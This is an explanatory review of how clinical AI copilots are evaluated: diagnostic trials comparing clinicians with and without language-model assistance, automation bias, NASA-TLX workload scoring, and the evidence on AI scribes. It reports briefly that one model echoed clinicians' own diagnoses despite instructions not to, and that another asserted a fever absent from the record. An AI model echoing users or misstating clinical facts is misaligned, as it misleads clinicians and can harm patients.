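# Evaluating clinical AI copilots by workload, diagnostic confidence and checking behaviour as well as accuracy

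## Why a copilot's accuracy does not show how safely clinicians will use it

A clinical AI copilot is software that gives a clinician suggestions, predictions, summaries or drafts, which the clinician reads and then accepts, edits or ignores. Diagnostic copilots suggest possible diagnoses from a description of the patient, or mark suspicious areas on a scan. Risk scores use data in the patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Search tools find and summarise earlier clinicians' notes in records that may run to hundreds of pages. Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the note, and similar tools draft replies to patients' messages. Many of the newer copilots run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

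Developers usually test a copilot's standalone accuracy, which is how often the AI is right when no clinician is involved. Assisted accuracy is how often clinicians are right when they work with the AI. It can fall well below standalone accuracy if clinicians overlook or reject good suggestions. It can also be higher, at least in principle, if clinicians catch the AI's mistakes and keep its correct answers. Researchers can only find out which happens by studying clinicians using the copilot.

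### The gap between the software and its users

The trial that drew attention to the gap dates from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour each to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so they were not in the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, such as the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual references. For each case the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group had written them.

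The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. These are marks for reasoning, so 76% does not mean that 76% of the patients received the right diagnosis. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show a benefit but could not rule out a modest one. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 with no physician involved. Its median score was 92%, and its estimated advantage in the statistical model over physicians who used conventional resources was 16 points. The interval for that estimate is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because it rests on three runs through six cases.

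Physicians with access to a tool that scored 92% on its own scored 76%, although all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians' prompts explained the gap. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote theirs however they chose, and a fifth of those with access had never used such a chatbot before.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have changed both the way of working and the model. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier trial's cases and scoring scheme but changed how clinicians and the AI worked together. They instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, mark where the two agreed and disagreed, and critique each candidate diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians in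 the analysis, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first and then consulted the AI.

Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who averaged 75%. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), and its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. So a better workflow can apparently close much of the gap, though the baseline calls for some caution. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who then consulted the AI, not from a separate control group, so part of their improvement could have come from taking a second look at the case.

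The mean score of 82% also does not show how often clinicians did worse after consulting the AI, how severe those declines were or how likely they were to harm a patient. Everett and colleagues argue that a safety assessment would have to estimate all three. Among the clinicians who answered first, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, or about 8%.

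Standalone tests also cannot detect how a clinician's input can change the software's output, because nobody enters an opinion during the test. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the clinician had answered first and in 3% when the AI had, even though the model's instructions were to disregard the clinician's answers. A copilot that repeats the user's opinion adds less information than its test score would suggest, and the user may well mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

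Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases. Their 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of complex kidney cases. The 44 in the control group worked without AI. The other 53 gave an answer, saw a suggestion GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. The main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis among the three listed. It was 37.2% without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The suggestions therefore closed about half of the gap between unassisted clinicians and the model.

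| Trial | Measure | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Median rubric score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, custom GPT-4 | Mean rubric score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (clinician first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | Top-3 accuracy | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The nephrology trial is the most informative of the three about where accuracy is lost. In 178 evaluations, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, even though the correct diagnosis was on the screen. Researchers call this underreliance, rejecting the AI when it is right. Overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong, hardly appeared. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear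 to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those followed by a correct suggestion, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. A study needs to include enough incorrect suggestions to measure how clinicians respond to them.

The study's design probably enlarges the benefit, because the control group had no reference material, unlike the controls in the 2023 trial. The before-and-after figures for the AI group probably overstate the benefit too. They rise from 25.4% to 57.5%, much more than the 20-point difference between the groups. The AI group's first answers were worse than the control group's, perhaps because participants who knew a suggestion was coming put less effort into their first attempt, or perhaps by chance. Either way, the comparison between groups is more reliable.

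Standalone performance has kept rising. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). The current high point is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, receives each case in stages. A simulated panel of clinical experts decides what to ask about the patient's history, which tests to order and how to revise the working diagnosis as results come in, as The Express Tribune described in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Physicians and AI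 systems go through the same steps on a benchmark that Microsoft's researchers introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital.

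These large margins come entirely from testing MAI-DxO and physicians separately. A hospital that wanted MAI-DxO as a copilot would need to know where its physicians would score between 36% and 83% when using it, and the study gives no estimate. The hospital trial that Microsoft plans with Beth Israel Deaconess may not provide one either. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, so the two will again be assessed separately. Evidence on clinicians working with such systems is scarce. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine that found only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data.

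### What happens to the person in the loop

Research on automation in other industries gives reasons to doubt that a clinician's review can only make an accurate tool safer, an idea that official requirements for human oversight rely on. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where machines had taken over most of the control work. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, with little thought for how to support those tasks. The operator must monitor the machine and, when it fails, call someone more experienced or take over.

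Taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill, but an operator who rarely does the work gets little practice at either. The machine also tends to fail on unusual cases, so the operator has to step in when the work is hardest. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder, and adds that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it.

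Medicine is going through a similar change. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's role as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. A physician who writes a note from scratch has to recall the consultation and decide what mattered, while one who reviews a draft has to notice what is wrong or missing in a text that reads fluently. People also remember material less well when they read it than when they produce it, and AHRQ warns that physicians who use scribes may therefore recall less about their patients. It also raises the possibility of deskilling, for example in a radiologist who gradually becomes less proficient at reading scans without the software.

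The best-known hazard for a clinician reviewing a copilot's output is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AHRQ notes that it is more likely under time pressure or high workload, which are often the problems managers introduce copilots to relieve. If clinicians save time by reading less carefully, they weaken the check on the copilot's errors. A related problem, automation complacency, is poor monitoring of a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients a day with a copilot that errs in one case in 200. The clinician then meets an error about once every two working weeks, among about 199 outputs that were right to accept. Higher standalone accuracy means fewer errors to catch, but probably also a smaller chance of catching each one. Whether patients are safer overall depends on how much that chance falls, which standalone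 accuracy does not measure.

The trials above do not settle this question. Their participants worked on written cases for about an hour and knew they were in a study, and Everett and colleagues reminded theirs that the AI's output could contain errors. These conditions encourage vigilance and are more like a clinician's first day with a copilot than their sixth month.

### Workload, confidence and checking

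Researchers therefore assess the clinician as well as the answer. Cognitive workload is the mental demand a task places on a person, usually measured by self-report. Two groups of clinicians can reach the same accuracy with very different workloads, and the group under more strain is less likely to sustain that accuracy through a full clinic. Accuracy does not capture this difference, and completion time captures it poorly. Bentegeac and colleagues found no difference in completion time between clinicians with and without AI, but a clinician can spend the same ten minutes thinking through a case or struggling with a doubtful suggestion. Checking AI output also adds work of its own, which researchers call verification burden. A fall in workload is ambiguous, because the copilot may have taken over tedious work or the clinician may have stopped thinking about the case.

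Diagnostic confidence is how sure clinicians say they are that their own diagnosis or risk estimate is right. It is distinct from trust in the AI, although the two can be hard to separate. Confidence affects what clinicians do next. A physician who doubts a diagnosis may order another test or call a colleague, while one who feels certain may start treatment. An accuracy score does not distinguish tentative errors from confident ones. In the nephrology trial, the median confidence rating was 7 after the AI's suggestion and 6 in the control group, but more than 40% of the assisted answers still missed the diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of participants in each group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence. Many had good reason, since their answers had improved or were already right. But such near-unanimous agreement is hard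 to reconcile with the cases in which marks fell, and an overall rating cannot show whether clinicians were more confident in those cases too.

Clinicians check an AI output by testing it against the record, the patient or another source, which many papers call verification. A correct final answer may follow from careful checking or from accepting an output that happened to be right, and accuracy is the same in both cases. The difference appears only when the output is wrong. In the same trial, one participant noticed that the AI's analysis listed a fever, went back to the case description and found a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the participant challenged the claim, the model retracted it. The rubric had no marks for catching the error. Another participant who missed it and still named the right disease would have lost no marks, though on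 a ward a false fever in the notes could lead to needless tests or antibiotics.

Sociotechnical safety treats safety as a property of the software, its users and their working conditions together. On this view, it makes little sense to certify a copilot as safe based on its accuracy without specifying the setting. The same model could be safe with a specialist who has ten minutes per case and the full record open, but unsafe with a tired junior doctor who has two minutes per case and a queue.

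## Measuring cognitive workload with the NASA Task Load Index

Researchers usually measure how hard clinicians find a task by asking them, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants give six ratings of a task, normally just after finishing it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of workload or burnout, 16 of which used the NASA-TLX or a form derived from it.

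The index comes from aviation. Hart and Staveland's 1988 *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the research behind it, which drew on 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. It defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so workload depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the task. Checking an AI-drafted discharge summary, for example, may be much more work for a doctor who has just come on shift than for one who knows the patient.

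### The six ratings

| Item | What participants rate | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
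| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low to high |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt | Low to high |

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. An earlier version had nine scales, but according to NASA's manual for the computerised form, some overlapped and others, such as fatigue, turned out to be irrelevant to workload. A study of copilots on night shifts would therefore need a separate question about tiredness.

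On the performance scale, a mark at the "good" end scores 0 and a mark at the "poor" end scores 100, because better performance usually goes with lower workload. Hart and Staveland warned that people may assume a high number means they did well. This mistake is most likely when participants give their ratings aloud without seeing the words "good" and "poor".

The performance item causes a further problem in diagnostic studies because it records how well participants think they did. A clinician who confidently accepts a wrong suggestion will probably rate their performance as good, which lowers the workload score. An overconfident group can then seem to have found the task easier. Researchers can spot this by reporting the performance item separately and comparing it with actual accuracy.

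### Scoring the form

The simplest score is the raw TLX, which is the average of the six ratings. The original method uses a weighted average. Participants see all 15 possible pairs of the six items and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. An item's weight is the number of times the participant chose it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights add up to 15. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15.

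Suppose a clinician has just worked through a case with a diagnostic copilot and answers as follows.

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 885 |

The raw TLX is 270 ÷ 6 = 45, and the weighted score is 885 ÷ 15 = 59. The weighted score is higher because physical demand, which lowers the raw average, has no weight, while mental demand and effort carry more than half the weight. If the clinician had misread the performance scale and marked 70 instead of 30, the raw TLX would have been 52 and the weighted score 64.

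Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people mean different things by workload and because tasks are hard for different reasons. Their participants took less than a minute to give the ratings and no more than two to complete the weighting. It is doubtful whether the weights justify the extra time. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review and experiment in human–computer interaction (HCI), call the weighting obsolete. They also point out that it is fairly arbitrary, because anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently will produce the weights 5, 4, 3,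 2, 1 and 0. The top item therefore always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one gets none, however close together the six really were.

Some researchers still defend the weights. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) asked people to do a small chart-reading task, fill in either the full or the raw form, and then rate the workload of filling it in. Among those who gave weights, the average score for the chart task was 65 with the weights and 52 without them. They argue that this shows the weights add information about what made the task hard for each person. However, only 20 people finished the study, seven of them with the full form, and a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. The full form also took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the raw form, and its users reported more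 frustration.

The raw score seems the better choice for most copilot studies, partly because the weighted score may need different weights for work with and without the copilot. NASA's manual recommends one set of weights for different versions of the same task and separate sets for distinctly different tasks. Writing a note and correcting one drafted by AI could well count as different tasks. With separate weights, the score could change between conditions even if all six ratings stayed the same.

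### When to hand out the form

NASA's manual allows ratings during a task, after each part of it or at the end. One reason not to wait long, according to Hart and Staveland, is that people can directly report only their most recent experience, and each new impression replaces the last.

Giving participants the NASA-TLX after every case is the only usual schedule that can show whether workload rose on the cases where the AI was wrong. It also takes the most time, adding as much as 20 minutes of form-filling to a session of 20 cases. Stopping to reflect after every case may change how participants work, and some will probably start to repeat their previous answers.

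Completing the form after each block of cases, for example ten with the copilot and ten without, takes much less time but gives a score that is harder to interpret, because workload rises and falls within a block. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates peak, average and accumulated workload, and they note that a single rating reflects all three in unknown proportions. One very difficult case near the end could skew the rating of the whole block, so researchers should put hard cases at similar points in both conditions.

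In a working clinic, a form at the end of the session may be the only practical option. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* (Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), 40 clinicians completed one after a clinic session with an AI scribe and another after a comparable session without it. But patients, interruptions and delays differ between sessions and can affect the ratings. The instructions also need to specify whether participants should rate the documentation or the whole session.

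One compromise is to ask a single question about mental effort after each case and give the full form after each block. Another is to record the screen and have participants rate the cases afterwards while watching the replay. NASA's manual reports that in two simulation studies, one of them with helicopters, ratings made this way correlated highly with ratings made at the time. In a diagnostic study, participants should give their ratings before they are told the right answers, because learning that they missed a diagnosis could change how they remember the work.

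### Short forms and why their totals do not compare

Many medical studies use only some of the six items. The four-item Physician Task Load keeps mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort. Three-item versions, such as the one Hudson and colleagues used, usually also drop physical demand. Some researchers average the items and others add them up, so their scores have very different ranges. The last two columns apply these forms to the clinician in the example above.

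| Form | Range if averaged | Range if added | Example, averaged | Example, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full form, raw | 0–100 | 0–600 | 45 | 270 |
| Physician Task Load | 0–100 | 0–400 | 51 | 205 |
| Three items | 0–100 | 0–300 | 65 | 195 |

The same answers from one person about one case can therefore produce a score of 45, 51, 59 or 65 out of 100, depending on the items and weights used. The ranges also change if each item runs from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 20, as in several of the studies Bang reviewed. Bang's summary table includes a NASA-TLX score of 57.1 from one study and 461.3 from another, which can only be a sum, presumably out of 600. A third study reports 1.86 on a seven-point scale.

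Percentages do not solve the problem, because they can be calculated in different ways. Hudson and colleagues converted three 0–20 ratings to 100-point scales and added them, giving a maximum total of 300. The total was 221.2 without the scribe and 118.2 with it, which they report as a difference of 60.7%. They divided the gap by the average of the two scores. Most readers would assume it was divided by the score without the scribe, which gives a fall of 47%. Bang's table repeats 60.7% as a reduction.

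Bang combined studies item by item, for example mental demand with mental demand, after converting the results to standard deviations, rather than pooling totals from altered forms. Yet the review also states that ambient scribes reduced NASA-TLX scores by 24 to 40 points. This range appears to combine a fall of 24.4 on the full form with one of 39.9 on the Physician Task Load. If the second study added its four items, its total runs to 400, so its fall of 39.9 is equivalent to about 10 points out of 100 and is the smaller of the two effects.

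Converting every form to a 100-point average doesn't change which items each form includes. Suppose a second copilot lowers the example clinician's mental demand, temporal demand and effort by 15 points each, but makes irritating mistakes that raise frustration from 35 to 80. The three-item score falls from 65 to 50, which looks like a clear success, while the raw TLX stays at 45. The burden of checking an unreliable tool is likely to raise frustration, which both short forms leave out.

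Researchers can justify a shorter form if it has been tested in the setting where they will use it. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, examined whether the index could use fewer dimensions for pilots in simulators and remain valid. Bang found that studies of clinical AI often used shortened or modified instruments without validating them separately. The full form takes less than a minute, so researchers rarely gain much by shortening it.

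### Criticism of the scale, and the replies

Critics have long questioned whether it makes sense to average the six ratings, since time pressure, frustration and self-rated success are not obviously measures of the same thing. Babaei and colleagues object that Hart and Staveland chose the six largely because they correlated with ratings of overall workload, rather than deriving them from a theory of workload. They also cite multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several separate pools of attention. For instance, someone reading a scan may be able to listen at the same time but not read a second text. A single overall score cannot show which pool is running out.

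Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, develop the objection using measurement theory. An average is only reliable if equal distances on a scale represent equal amounts. Suppose a clinician rates one task 50 for both mental demand and frustration, and another 20 for mental demand and 75 for frustration. The averages are 50 and 47.5, so the first task looks harder. But if the scale is compressed near the top, so that a rating of 75 represents 90 units of frustration, the second task averages 55 and the order reverses. Research that Babaei and colleagues cite suggests that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve, with unequal distances between points.

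Hart responds to the complaint that the items overlap by arguing that they correlate because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. The 1988 data give this some support, since the six ratings together explained between 78% and 90% of the variation in people's ratings of overall workload. That shows the items capture what people mean by workload, but not that equal differences in the average represent equal differences in workload. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* offers a different defence, that from an operational point of view constructs like workload do not have to reflect an empirical reality, because their purpose is to predict. This standard is reasonable but demanding, and it requires researchers to decide what the score should predict. In any case, reporting the six items alongside the total is an easy safeguard. Hart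 considered the separate items one of the form's continuing strengths, because they can help designers locate the source of a problem.

It is also unclear how well people can report their workload. Hart and Staveland accepted that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not the processes behind it, and that they seldom put a number on how hard something felt. Still, the ratings are fairly stable. When the same people rated the same tasks four weeks apart, the correlation between the two sets was 0.83. That evidence came after the original package was released. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) records a test of validity for the original package but no measure of reliability.

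The most worrying recent result comes from an experiment by Babaei and colleagues, in which 98 people typed by pressing a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Participants needed about twice as many steps per character in the hard version (11.8 against 5.6), but their average raw TLX score was lower (48 against 52), and the difference in scores was not significant.

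This is weaker evidence against the scale than it first appears. The hard version had twice as many steps, each half as long, so both versions came to a little under six seconds per character and the hard one may not have felt much harder. Each participant also tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. This second problem is more relevant to copilot studies, because two groups of clinicians who each see one condition may give similar ratings even when their workloads differ. In a crossover study, each participant works both with and without the AI and can compare the two.

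A crossover also helps with differences in how people use the scale, since some rarely go above 60 while others start there. Hart describes participants who fit their ratings to the range of tasks in the experiment, or whose rating of one task depends on what they did just before it. NASA's procedure includes practice with the scales, and examples of easy and hard cases beforehand can give participants a common range. Hart and Staveland also found that ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than on paper. *Design Matters* (2025) and Taylor, in *Tipping the Scales*, add that researchers have no standard for the visual design of the scales or for rounding the answers, and that these choices may affect the results. A study should therefore use the same form on the same device throughout, and its report should describe both. Babaei and colleagues found that only five of 75 papers sampled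 from the main HCI conference mentioned the format.

These differences make it hard to say what counts as a high score or a meaningful change. Hart wrote in 2006 that the field was a long way from having a "redline" that would hold across different tasks, meaning a score above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite two attempts at reference values. One found an average of 42 across 556 papers. The other found scores from about 6 to 88, including averages of 12 and 15 for people who had nothing to do but wait. Such figures can show that a result is unusual, but not that it is unsafe. A minimum important difference is also hard to set, because ten points may represent more work near the top of the scale than in the middle, and moving from paper to a computer can produce most of a ten-point difference by itself.

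Researchers can make workload scores easier to interpret by including cases of known difficulty. If complex cases score 20 points higher than routine ones without AI, a copilot that lowers the score on complex cases by 10 points has removed about half of that gap, which is more meaningful to a clinical reader than the 10 points alone. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a study on forecasting workload with simulated users, has a design that would suit this purpose. In one of its tasks, participants draft an email from a tidy guide, a guide with several schedules to choose between, or a rambling memo. The second version makes the task more complex, while the third adds work through poor presentation. A similar set of cases could help separate the difficulty of the patient's case from the difficulty of using the copilot's display.

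Finally, workload and performance do not always change together. Hart notes that people may perform well on a difficult task but with an unacceptably high workload, and that watching for rare events can be very tiring even though it looks undemanding. Hart and Staveland describe the reverse, where people keep their workload down by dropping tasks or accepting a lower standard, as a clinician does by no longer checking a copilot's output. Poor performance can also raise workload ratings, because people who realise they are failing tend to report more workload. In the typing experiment, the correlation between raw TLX and performance was only −0.23, and Babaei and colleagues advise against using the scale to predict performance.

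### Other ways to measure workload

Some of the alternatives avoid self-report altogether, although each has blind spots of its own.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paas scale | Overall mental effort on each case, in a few seconds | Time pressure, frustration and the source of the effort |
| Secondary task | Loss of spare attention, even if the participant has not noticed it | Load on senses or skills that the second task does not use |
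| Pupil size | Changes in effort from one moment to the next | Effort hidden by changes in light |
| Heart rate and its variability | Strain over several minutes or longer | Brief peaks, and whether the cause was mental, physical or emotional |
| Task time | Delays and time savings | How hard the person worked during that time |

The Paas scale, which the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992, is a single rating of mental effort, usually on nine points, and is short enough to use after every case. It comes from research on learning, where "cognitive load" means the demands that material places on a learner's memory. Babaei and colleagues advise against treating cognitive load as identical to workload. Because the scale is also a self-report, it shares most of the weaknesses described above.

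In a secondary-task study, participants do something simple alongside their main work, such as pressing a button whenever they hear a tone. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves them less spare attention. If multiple resource theory is right, a tone may be a poor test of how demanding a long AI summary is to read, because hearing and reading draw on partly separate resources. The extra task can also disrupt the main one, which makes it hard to justify with real patients.

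Pupils widen with mental effort, usually within about a second, so an eye tracker can show which part of a case was hard. They respond even more strongly to light. A copilot that opens a bright white panel on a dark radiology screen will make pupils shrink however hard the radiologist is thinking, so the screen needs to be equally bright with and without the copilot. Heart rate tends to rise under strain, while the variation in time between beats tends to fall. Wearable sensors can record both throughout a clinic, but walking, caffeine and anxiety also affect both measures.

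These measures may not agree, even when both are questionnaires. Babaei and colleagues also gave their participants the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 questions about specific demands such as short-term memory and visual attention. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with raw TLX scores. Researchers should therefore choose a measure that suits the kind of load they expect the copilot to change, and name it as the main workload outcome before they see the data.

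Task time is the easiest measure to collect, because most record systems already log it, but it is also the one most easily mistaken for workload. Bang reviewed a German study of an AI aid for prostate MRI in which average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes while NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. The radiologists may have spent the extra minutes on easy but slow work, or the scale may have missed a real increase in effort. Either way, the department would need about seven more minutes of reading time for each scan.

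## What workload studies have found for scribes, imaging aids and alerts

Most of the evidence on copilots and workload concerns AI scribes, which account for 13 of the 21 studies in Bang's 2026 review. The review covered 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Of the other eight studies, three tested imaging aids, three tested decision-support tools, one tested AI drafts of replies to patients, and one tested an app for nurses with burnout. Scribes seem to reduce workload for clinicians who volunteer to use them, though probably by less than the most striking studies suggest. The results for imaging aids and decision support conflict, and at least one alert made the work harder.

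### Pooled results for AI scribes

Bang combined results only for scribes, because the studies of other tools differed too much in what they measured and how. The certainty ratings use GRADE, a standard four-level scale from very low to high.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD (−3.64 to 1.07) | Not estimable | Very low |
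| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 SD (−2.81 to −0.11) | Not estimable | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD (−2.16 to −0.42) | Not estimable | Moderate |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points (−0.58 to −0.12) | −1.03 to 0.33 | Low |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | 0.06 to 3.82 | Low |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 SD (−1.10 to 0.61) | Not estimable | Low |

The first three outcomes are NASA-TLX items, and SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. A fall of 1.29 SD is very large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average clinician with a scribe reports less effort than about 90% of clinicians without one. Work exhaustion comes from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, where the highest and lowest possible scores are four points apart. The burnout result means about 180 fewer clinicians with burnout per 1,000.

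The confidence intervals are wide because Bang chose a cautious method. With only two studies, it makes each interval about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional method would. Two studies give a poor estimate of how much results vary between settings, and the conventional method makes little allowance for this. Its interval for mental demand would have been −1.65 to −0.93, which looks conclusive despite that uncertainty.

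A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, such as the next hospital to buy a scribe. Both of the intervals Bang could calculate include the possibility of no benefit, and the one for burnout runs from a 94% fall in the odds to an almost fourfold rise. Three studies are too few to predict the effect at a new hospital, so this range isn't evidence that scribes cause burnout.

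The abstract rates the certainty of the evidence for reduced workload as moderate, but the table of pooled results gives that rating only to effort. The main text bases the overall rating on all 13 scribe studies, although it reports that four of them used burnout questionnaires and no workload scale. It does not mark the evidence down for risk of bias, partly because there were two randomised trials, but neither trial contributed to the pooled workload results.

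Those results come from two uncontrolled before-and-after studies of the same product, Abridge. The studies are *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, by Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), and a study of 100 clinicians at Sutter Health by Stults and colleagues. The work exhaustion result includes both trials, but its third study tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages, not a scribe. For workload itself, "low" seems a fairer overall rating than "moderate".

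### The main randomised trials

The larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or usual care for two months. The main outcome was time spent in notes, measured from computer logs. Compared with usual care, it fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX was not statistically significant.

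Physicians also completed the four-item Physician Task Load, which the trial scored from 0 to 400. Relative to the control group, scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX (interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 points with Nabla (interval from a fall of 63.8 to a rise of 0.4). On a 100-point scale, these are falls of about 10 and 8 points, and neither exceeds the 10 points that Bang treats as the smallest meaningful difference.

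Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the averages include a lot of work done without AI. Frequent users may have gained more, but it is hard to tell how much more from this trial, because physicians chose when to use the scribes and may have picked the visits where they were most likely to help.

The other trial gave every participant the scribe, but at different times. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) randomly split 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin into three groups that started using Abridge six weeks apart. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare clinicians who have the tool with those still waiting during the rollout, and each clinician before and after the switch. The statistical model adjusts for the calendar period so that a quiet month or a new hospital policy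 is not mistaken for an effect of the scribe.

The trial had two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment. The burnout score, which combines work exhaustion and disengagement, fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62) on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.04, and the threshold was 0.025 because the researchers had divided the usual 0.05 between the two outcomes.

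Cheng (2026) reports in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that task load also fell, but this was one of ten secondary outcomes. Clinicians spent around 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. After-hours work appeared to fall, but the reduction was no longer significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

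Studies with weaker designs have generally found larger falls in workload than the 8 to 10 points in the trial by Lukac and colleagues. Olson and colleagues found a fall of 2.64 points out of 10, equivalent to 26 out of 100, and an uncontrolled study of 48 DAX users found a fall of 24. Bias probably explains part of the gap but may not explain all of it, because the crossover study by Hudson and colleagues had a comparison condition and still found a fall equivalent to 34 points. That study compared work done with and without the scribe, whereas the scores in the Lukac trial also reflect the many visits in which physicians did not use their scribe.

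### Imaging aids and alerts

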